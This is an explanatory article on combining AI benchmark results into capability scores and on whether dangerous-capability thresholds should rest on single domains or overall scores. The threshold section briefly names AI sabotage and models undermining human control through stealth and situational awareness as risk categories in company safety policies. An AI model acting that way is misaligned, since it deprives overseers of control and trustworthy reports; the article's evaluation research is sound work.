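The weights also depend on the list of benchmarks. Each benchmark counts as one result, whether it has 30 questions or, like MMLU, about 16,000. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. They used whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable.

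### When models take different tests

The ECI's main practical advantage is that models don't all need to take the same tests. Suppose two tests have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and again ignore the penalty.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test | Average of known scores | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | Not taken | 60% | 0.41 |
| Q | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 0.75 |

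P's estimate is the value of C for which σ(C) = 0.6. Q's two scores imply very different abilities, 0 on the easier test and 1.8 on the harder one, and least squares gives a value in between. Q ranks higher, although P scored higher on the only test that both took.

Ranking Q above P could be right, because averaging the known scores would penalize Q for taking a harder test, and 45% on that test is impressive. But P never took the harder test, so the ranking in the table depends mostly on a prediction that P, with a capability of 0.41, would get about 17% on it. If P took the test and got more than about 32%, it would rank above Q, even though 32% is 13 points below Q's score.

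Requiring four benchmarks makes large errors of this kind less likely, but the missing results are not a random sample. A developer can raise a model's estimate by publishing only the results that are better than its other results predict. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

If two models took the same tests and the slopes are positive, a model that dominates the other also gets the higher estimate. This can fail when results are missing. For example, if Q had scored 59% on the easier test and P's result on the harder one were missing, P could be better at both tests and still rank below Q.

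### Agreement is different from importance

Discrimination shows how well a test or question agrees with the others, not how much it matters. Suppose a biology question asks for a crucial step in making a dangerous pathogen, and only one model, mediocre at everything else, can answer it. Item response theory gives the question little or no weight because it disagrees with the rest of the test, but a safety evaluator would probably consider it the most important result of all. Routine coding questions could have much higher discriminations simply because every generally strong model passes them.

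Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". In its 2025 data, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny model built for programming, solved 35% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the much larger general model Falcon-40B solved 25%. Yet Qwen's ECI score was about 85 and Falcon's was about 104. Falcon may well be the better general model, but someone who needs GSM8K-style answers should choose Qwen.

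The two-parameter model can't represent such a pair correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that an AI model with more ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every question. Predicted profiles therefore never cross, and the two-parameter model must treat every real crossing as a prediction error. LSIRM places AI models and questions on a map and adds a term to the Rasch model so that the distance between an AI model and a question affects the chance of success. Two AI models can then each be better at different questions.

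Even a perfect fit wouldn't show what a test measures. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark whose questions came from the web, so models may have seen the answers in training. Results could follow the Rasch model exactly and still measure how much each model memorised. IRT finds the weights that best fit a particular collection of tests, and those weights are useful for predicting other results of the same kind. Treating them as the right weights for judging usefulness or danger requires an argument that the tests represent what matters.

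### Rankings by government evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks models with IRT. In a report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 models on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks. CAISI chose the Rasch model because it is simple and predicts well. It then converts abilities into points on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

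CAISI set the weights itself rather than estimating them from the data. It weighted five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. If it applied these weights to the likelihood in the usual way, models tested on the same tasks must rank in the order of their weighted average scores. The published figures are consistent with this order.

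| Model | Equal-weighted average of five domains | CAISI's IRT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 800 ± 28 |

The averages cover only the nine benchmarks in the report's main table, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from part of the cybersecurity benchmark. IRT puts these three models on a different scale but in the same order as the averages. Its main benefit is to let older models, which were tested on different benchmarks, appear on the same chart.

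The 199-point gap between Opus and DeepSeek means that Opus should have about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any task. But DeepSeek scored one to five points higher on all three mathematics benchmarks, and it also scored higher on the science benchmark FrontierScience. These leads are small enough to be noise, but the mathematics results don't suggest a threefold advantage for Opus, so the single score probably misdescribes the two models in mathematics.

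CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits one Rasch model for overall capability and a separate one for cybersecurity. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, in cybersecurity. The order of two models also reverses within software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, but lost by 17 points on PortBench, which asks them to translate programs into other languages. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors.

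The missing-test problem also arises in practice. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI could run only some of their cybersecurity tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the model's overall cybersecurity score from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Because the estimate relies on one benchmark, the report gives Kimi a wider confidence interval than the other models.

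A wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but probably not for the chance that Kimi's skill at ExploitBench differs from its other cybersecurity skills. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 points on a set of hacking puzzles. A score based on ExploitBench alone would put the two models close together. The joint assessment also tested Kimi in a simulated attack on a company network, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. These results were not part of the IRT estimate, but they support its placement of Kimi between GLM-5.2 and the best US models.

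Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST argue more generally for statistical models of this kind. They find that explicit models can separate the sources of variation in results and estimate how difficult each question is, which a simple average can't do. That is a good reason to fit such a model even if people choose the weights for the final ranking.

### Difficulty measured in human working time

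METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, takes the difficulties from outside the AI results. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated how long each of a set of mainly software tasks takes a skilled person. They then fitted a curve for each AI model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the human working time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. The task's difficulty is the logarithm of t, and the model's ability is the logarithm of h. A horizon of two hours means that the model has about a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two hours. The two hours are how long people take, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish much sooner.

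METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a model doesn't change the horizons of the others. In the ECI, new results can shift every score slightly. Human time also gives METR's scale a meaning that ECI points lack. But working time measures only one kind of difficulty. A long, repetitive task may be easy for an AI model, and a task that takes an expert five minutes may depend on knowledge the model doesn't have.

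Each AI model has its own slope β, whereas in the two-parameter model each question has its own slope. Two AI models' curves can therefore cross. Suppose X has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7, and Y has a horizon of three hours and a slope of 1.2, using natural logarithms. X is ahead at 50% success, but at 80% success X can handle tasks of about 33 minutes and Y tasks of about 57 minutes. So even on a single scale of difficulty, ranking the models requires deciding how reliable they have to be.

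The capability estimates agree fairly well with measured time horizons. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, while single benchmarks with enough data typically explained about 62%. This suggests that the combined score is informative about performance on long software tasks, though some agreement is expected because the ECI includes many software and reasoning tests.

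### Several abilities and a paradox

If one ability can't represent crossing profiles, an obvious remedy is to estimate several. With two abilities, a common version is

P(right answer) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where a₁ and a₂ show how much the question draws on each ability and d sets its difficulty. The abilities are compensatory, meaning that a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. When the picture is too noisy, a good ear can compensate. Other tasks don't work this way. A model that can't read a circuit diagram won't repair the circuit, however good its mathematics is.

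Suppose we fit a compensatory item response model to a test with ten pure mathematics questions and ten mixed ones that draw equally on mathematics and coding. All the questions have d = 0 and weights of 1 on the abilities they need. An AI model gets five of each kind right. The mathematics results put its mathematics ability θ₁ at 0, and the mixed results require θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, so its coding ability θ₂ is also 0.

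Now suppose the model gets one more mathematics question right, making six out of ten. This raises θ₁ to 0.41. Its results on the mixed questions haven't changed, so θ₁ + θ₂ must still be 0, and θ₂ falls to −0.41. The predicted chance of success on a pure coding question with d = 0 falls from 50% to 40%, although the model did no worse on any question.

*Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman, 2009) showed that many response models and estimation methods can produce this effect. In the common compensatory models, maximum likelihood estimation is certain to produce it for some patterns of answers. The effect disappears if every question draws on only one ability, but many real tasks need more than one.

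van Rijn and Rijmen (2012), in *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results*, identify it as a case of "explaining away". If a lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. In the same way, learning that a model is good at mathematics accounts for more of its success on the mixed questions and leaves less for coding to explain. As an inference about coding ability, this is reasonable. As a way of awarding marks, it seems unfair, and Hooker and colleagues question whether such methods are suitable for high-stakes tests. In AI safety it would also create a loophole, because a developer could lower a model's estimated ability in a dangerous field by improving its results in a harmless one.

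In *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Finkelman, Hooker and Wang (2010) found the effect in a real test of two abilities. A substantial percentage of results were paradoxical when they assumed beforehand that the abilities were unrelated. When they assumed a positive correlation, paradoxical results still occurred but were rarer, because good results in one ability then count as some evidence of the other.

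Estimating several abilities also requires more data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post from 2026, builds on a version of the ECI that gives a range of plausible values for each ability. It divides capability into four abilities and includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts. Four of the ten runs reached a different solution from the others. That solution placed the human groups slightly differently and shifted the forecast dates for AI overtaking them by a few months to several years.

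## Do model abilities reduce to one number?

Estimating several abilities takes more data than estimating one and can produce paradoxical results, so it is worth doing only if a single ability leaves out something important. Researchers use principal component analysis and factor analysis to measure how much a single ability leaves out. Both methods start from the correlations between test scores across many models.

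### Principal components and factors

The first step is to rescale each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Twelve tests then have a total variance of 12. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and the share of the total variance it captures is its own variance divided by 12. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

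If every pair of d tests has the same non-negative correlation r, the first principal component captures a share (1 + (d − 1)r)/d of the variance in standardized scores. For nine tests, that is 56% when r is 0.5 and still 11% when r is 0.

A large first component doesn't prove that there is a general ability. A general ability requires weights with the same sign on every test. Among the four invented models, the first component captures about 70% of the variance, but its weights are positive for coding and mathematics and negative for biology and cybersecurity, so it separates the models that are good at coding from the rest.

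Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With one factor, a model's score on test j is

score = λⱼF + uⱼ,

where F is the model's value on the factor, λⱼ is the test's loading, and uⱼ contains both test-specific skill and chance error. On rescaled scores, λⱼ² is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor, so a loading of 0.9 means 81%. Principal component analysis has no term like uⱼ. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it therefore treats a test's quirks, such as an awkward answer format, as part of the models' capabilities. Some studies report the first factor's share of common variance, which leaves out uⱼ, and this figure is not comparable with a share of total variance.

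Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. The usual rule, parallel analysis, is to keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

### How much one factor captures

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, so they checked it by repeating it with a Bayesian method.

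Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or training compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed "observational" scaling laws, which instead use a few principal components of the model's benchmark scores and an S-shaped curve to predict its results on other tasks. Kearns applied this method to 19 reasoning tasks, holding out one task at a time and predicting the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.47, against 3.56 for predictions from size alone. But the first component captured at least 73% of the variance each time, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflected model size.

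Later studies have generally found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one across 591 models, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared that result with a smaller sample of major releases. Two of the newer studies, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), both use scores from Artificial Analysis, so they do not independently confirm each other.

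| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |

Krakauer says that in tests of people, the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variance. The figures for these models are higher, but the models range from weak early systems to some of the strongest of their time, whereas people in a study are usually of similar ages and have similar brains.

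The number of factors is much less certain than the existence of a large first one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using a rule that tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such results conflict because each study includes different tests and models.

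The size of the first factor also depends on technical choices. Kearns's figure of 72% assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When Kearns assumed an S-shaped curve and let model size influence the abilities, the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14%. The change of curve seems to explain most of the drop in the first factor's share, because the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns, however, presents the drop as the result of removing a factor that merely stood for size. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

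### "Claudiness" and other remaining differences

The best-known second dimension comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks. The second gave positive weights to tasks a model carries out as an agent, such as operating a computer, doing simulated office work and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It also gave negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

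The five models with the highest values on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini could both be near the bottom because this component is uncorrelated with general strength. Epoch AI took this pattern as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents.

This second component was only borderline larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the similarity between related models. Five successive Claude models probably amount to closer to one independent observation than five. Still, Claude's strength in software also appears in later results.

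*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure of the differences that a single number doesn't capture. It fits a line that predicts a model's score on science questions (GPQA Diamond) from its score on software problems (SWE-bench Verified). It calls models above the line "reasoning-rich" and those below it "coding-rich".

Even a single benchmark can contain several dimensions. *BenchScope* (2026) applied principal component analysis to the individual tasks in two coding benchmarks. The first component captured 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench. In BigCodeBench, the second component separated models specialised in code from general ones. The third and later components depended on which models were in the sample, so much of the remaining variance may be noise.

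Zhu tested whether the smaller factors are useful for prediction. For each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, he predicted the scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of those tests explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which is compatible with the improvement because a small dimension can improve predictions slightly without standing out from random data in a sample of 96.

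### Why the leaders' profiles still cross

One factor can explain nearly all the variation across models and still fail to rank the best ones. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general skill plus a skill specific to that test, with all these skills independent and normally distributed. Across all models, general skill has a variance of 9 and each specific skill a variance of 1, so the correlation between two tests is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among leading models of similar strength, general skill has a variance of only 0.5. Their specific skills vary as much as before, so the correlation falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33.

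| | All models | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two tests | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Share of the first component, nine tests | 91% | 41% |
| Chance that one of two models dominates, two tests | 86% | 61% |
| Chance that one of two models dominates, nine tests | 63% | 10% |

Statisticians call this range restriction. Two models drawn from the whole population typically differ by about 4.2 points in general skill and 1.4 in any specific skill, so the stronger one usually does better on every task. But two leading models typically differ by only 1 point in general skill, which a 1.4-point difference in a specific skill can easily outweigh.

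Choosing the leaders by their average score makes crossings even more common. If two models have the same average, neither can dominate the other, because a model that leads on one test must trail on at least one other.

Real benchmarks show signs of the same effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as mathematics or coding) and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that the range of model release dates strongly affects these figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The reading test Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it may well rank some of them differently from other tests.

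Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score the value predicted from the model's release date. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is in the expected direction, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the fall may not be real.

Krakauer divided the models by period instead. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. He reads this as growing specialisation. But the first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four. Four models allow at most three components, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in random data.

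Chance errors also matter more among the leading models, because the errors are larger relative to the real differences between those models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to the answers of 5,055 models on 858 questions. Even with that much data, the margins of error were too wide to rank the leading models decisively on these factors.

### Separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

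Epoch AI also publishes versions of the ECI for single domains. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates the mathematics and software versions by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks in that domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

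Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 get the same scores in every domain as on the general index, so all domains appear to advance at the same average pace. The scores therefore can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software, but they can show that a model or a company's models are unusually good at a domain compared with other models.

Among the leading models of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score is 4 points above its general score, and its software score is 2 points below. Claude Fable 5.1's software score is 3 points above its general score. These gaps are moderately large, since Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. But they are about as large as the margin of error on a general score. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a general score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

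A gap that recurs across many models is better evidence than a single gap. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models' software scores were higher than their general scores in most generations. Their mathematics scores were lower, though those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

Epoch AI used a different method for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. It added 34, fitted all the benchmarks together, and then estimated each model's cybersecurity score in the usual way. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but no general one.

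Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on many older cybersecurity benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum. With newer and harder tests included, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The 90% intervals, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap slightly.

A domain score can hide differences just as a general score can. Most of the cybersecurity benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known software flaws. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at this, but that the evidence on how well it finds new flaws was much less clear.

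### Is the general factor a real ability?

A general factor is a pattern in the scores that could have several causes. Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

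Psychologists have argued about the same question in human intelligence for over a century. Krakauer recalls Charles Spearman's idea that a "mental energy" lies behind all tests, and the rival theory of Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that tests can correlate just because they draw on overlapping skills. Suppose there are thousands of small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 73% of them. Any two tests then share about 73% of the skills each one uses, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.73. This matches Epoch AI's median, even though the example includes no general ability.

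Other factors also lead AI models to improve together. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping internet text, that each new model is built to improve on the last, and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may also contribute. Epoch AI suspects that new tests attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would leave out tests that rank models in an unusual order.

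Model size is the best-documented influence on the correlation between tasks. Kearns found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's parameter count, so size explains part of the agreement but not most of it. The rest could come from a general ability, or from differences in training data and methods. Many models on that leaderboard are also variants of the same few originals, which can make scores on different tests rise and fall together.

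It is also unclear whether adjusting for size is the right test. If larger models are better at everything because size gives them a real general ability, the adjustment removes the ability the test is meant to detect. The same applies to adjusting for release date, since the part of the scores linked to time includes real progress, as Zhu notes.

The history of AI supports both views. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, since they would need less of it if skills transferred freely. But developers might spend that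 money even if transfer were strong, as long as direct training worked faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up after reasoning models appeared, on the ECI and on two measures centred on programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML, where models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools. This is some further evidence for the contingent view, because developers had not focused on that kind of task. However, there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

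More tests of this kind would help, especially if they used new questions and tested skills that nobody had trained models for. If scores on them closely followed the general factor among models of similar size and date, a real common ability would be much more likely. But, as Epoch AI says, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

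Developers could get stronger evidence by giving some copies of one model extra training in coding and others the same amount in biology, then testing all of them on subjects that neither kind of training covered. In a deep world, both groups would improve in all subjects compared with copies without the extra training. In a contingent world, each group would improve mainly in its own subject, and a company could make a model much better at one dangerous skill while hardly changing its general score.

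## Should a dangerous-capability threshold rest on one domain or on an overall score?

A safety rule based on an overall score could easily miss a model that has improved at only one dangerous skill. AI companies mostly avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, most of which describe levels of dangerous capability that require new safeguards.

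### The thresholds at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. For each, it lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans and those it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of danger and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a particular route. It also has "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks.

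| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helping people with basic training to make known weapons; replacing rare experts in making new ones | High: helping novices to make known weapons. Critical: helping experts to create a dangerous new one, or doing all the engineering without people | Helping people with low to medium resources to cause severe harm, with a tracked level for significant harm (both include nuclear and radiological weapons) |
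| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws. Critical: doing this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helping enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replacing top research teams or dramatically speeding them up | High: acting as a strong assistant to every researcher. Critical: full automation, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Substantially faster progress; full automation |
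| Other | Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | No threshold | Large-scale manipulation; a tracked level for undermining human control |

In all three policies, crossing one threshold is enough to require safeguards, whatever the model's other scores are. Weakness in biology therefore doesn't make up for strength in hacking, as it could in a weighted average. The rule also differs from dominance because it doesn't require comparing the model with another one.

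Some single thresholds require several abilities at once. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and in secret. Google's tracked level for undermining human control requires both stealth and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about the model's deployment).

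Separate thresholds also show which safeguards a model needs. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's verdict that both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but that only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's "capability profile". A company couldn't tell from an overall score whether to block questions about viruses or about software flaws.

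### Why an overall cut-off fails

Suppose the limits are 70 for biology and 80 for cybersecurity. In the table of invented models, B crosses the biology limit with 75, and D crosses the cybersecurity limit with 85. A crosses neither, with 40 and 50, but has the highest mean, 60, against 59 for B and 55 for D. A cut-off on the mean must be 55 or lower to cover both B and D, so it also covers A. Exempting A would require a cut-off above 60, which would exempt all four models.

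Leaving coding and mathematics out of the average works for these four models but can fail for others. The average of biology and cybersecurity is 58 for B, 67.5 for D, 45 for A and 40 for C, so a cut-off of 50 classifies all four correctly. But suppose a new model, F, scores 60 in coding, 60 in mathematics, 69 in biology and 79 in cybersecurity. F is just under both limits, yet its average in the two dangerous subjects is 74, so any cut-off that flags B and D would also flag F.

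No other set of weights would let a cut-off on the weighted average cover B and D without also covering F. B beats F only in biology, by 6 points, and trails by 38 in cybersecurity, so it has the higher index only if biology has more than six times the weight of cybersecurity. D beats F only in cybersecurity, also by 6 points, and trails by 19 in biology, so it has the higher index only if cybersecurity has more than three times the weight of biology. These conditions can't both hold, so F always scores at least as high as either B or D.

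The rule can be reduced to a single number by dividing each of a model's scores by the limit for that domain and taking the largest result. A model with 1 or more has crossed a threshold. B gets 75/70, or 1.07, and D gets 85/80, or 1.06, while F gets 0.99 and A gets 0.63. Unlike with an average, a low score in one domain can't offset a high score in another.

It is debatable whether F should count as below the threshold. If an attack needs both biology and hacking, F could well be more dangerous than B, which is poor at hacking. Separate limits don't account for such combinations unless the company adds a threshold for the combined task.

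### Tasks with several steps

A single domain score can also mislead, because a harmful project usually has several steps. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for new weapons only if it can replace rare experts throughout the project, from design to dissemination.

Suppose a task has three steps and fails if any step fails. An uneven model succeeds at the steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and an even model succeeds at each with a probability of 0.6.

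| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.216 |

If the steps are independent, the product is the chance of completing the whole task. The average puts the wrong model first because it lets success at two steps make up for failure at the third. The minimum gives the right order here but not always. A model with a 0.5 chance of success at every step has a higher minimum than the uneven model, but completes the task only 12.5% of the time. The minimum also ignores the number of steps. A model with a 0.9 chance at each of ten steps completes all ten only 35% of the time.

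The product is reliable only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. Without that assumption, the uneven model's chance of completing the task could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the even model's anything from 0 to 0.6. The chance is highest when the same attempts succeed at every step, as they might if success at each step depends on whether the user gets past the model's safeguards.

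If attackers can make five independent attempts at each step and recognise a success, the uneven model's chance rises to 67% and the even model's to 97%. But repeated attempts won't help much if a model fails because it lacks necessary knowledge.

Outside help can even reverse the order. If a human expert does the third step perfectly, the uneven model's chance is 0.81 and the even model's is 0.36. The help could also come from another AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, warns that testing models one at a time can miss such combinations. One model may be good at ideas and another at carrying them out, so an attacker who uses both could get past obstacles that neither can overcome alone.

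A threshold should specify who is using the model, because users differ in which steps they can do without it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for new weapons is about well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model that fails at one step could be useless to the first group, who can't do that step themselves, and very useful to the second, who can.

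Developers often look for bottlenecks, which are steps that experts think an attacker couldn't complete without the model's help. If the model fails at a bottleneck, they can conclude that the risk is low without testing the other steps. This applies the minimum rule, but it depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats might still help in ways that nobody tested.

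Testing the whole task avoids assuming independence. In its GPT-5.6 system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies the release, OpenAI reported that two of the models could find software flaws and pieces of an attack but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish. OpenAI rated them High rather than Critical.

### General scores as a first screen

End-to-end tests are slow and expensive, so developers need a quick, inexpensive way to decide which models to test fully. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer can usually skip the full tests. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding. Developers can get an earlier warning during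 training by measuring how well the model predicts scientific text.

Google uses a similar screen for new versions of a model it has already assessed. It looks at general benchmarks, along with features such as the model's size, to decide whether the new version has improved enough to need another full assessment. It may also use the screen for models behind the frontier.

The Frontier Model Forum gives no figure for the correlation it relies on, but Epoch AI's median of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories allows a rough estimate of how many dangerous models such a screen would miss. The estimate assumes that general scores and scores in a dangerous domain have a joint normal distribution with that correlation, and that the top 10% of models in the domain are dangerous. The table shows what share of the dangerous models a company would find if it fully tested only the models with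 the highest general scores. The last column instead uses a correlation of 0.33, the figure for leading models in the earlier example of range restriction.

| Models tested fully | Dangerous models found if the correlation is 0.68 | Dangerous models found if the correlation is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by general score | 45% | 23% |
| Top 20% | 67% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 94% | 73% |

The real figures could be better, because a general score combines many benchmarks and is less noisy than a single benchmark. Even so, the screen works much better for clearing weak models than for choosing among strong ones. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice that comparisons on general benchmarks are usually enough for models behind the frontier but become less reliable near a threshold.

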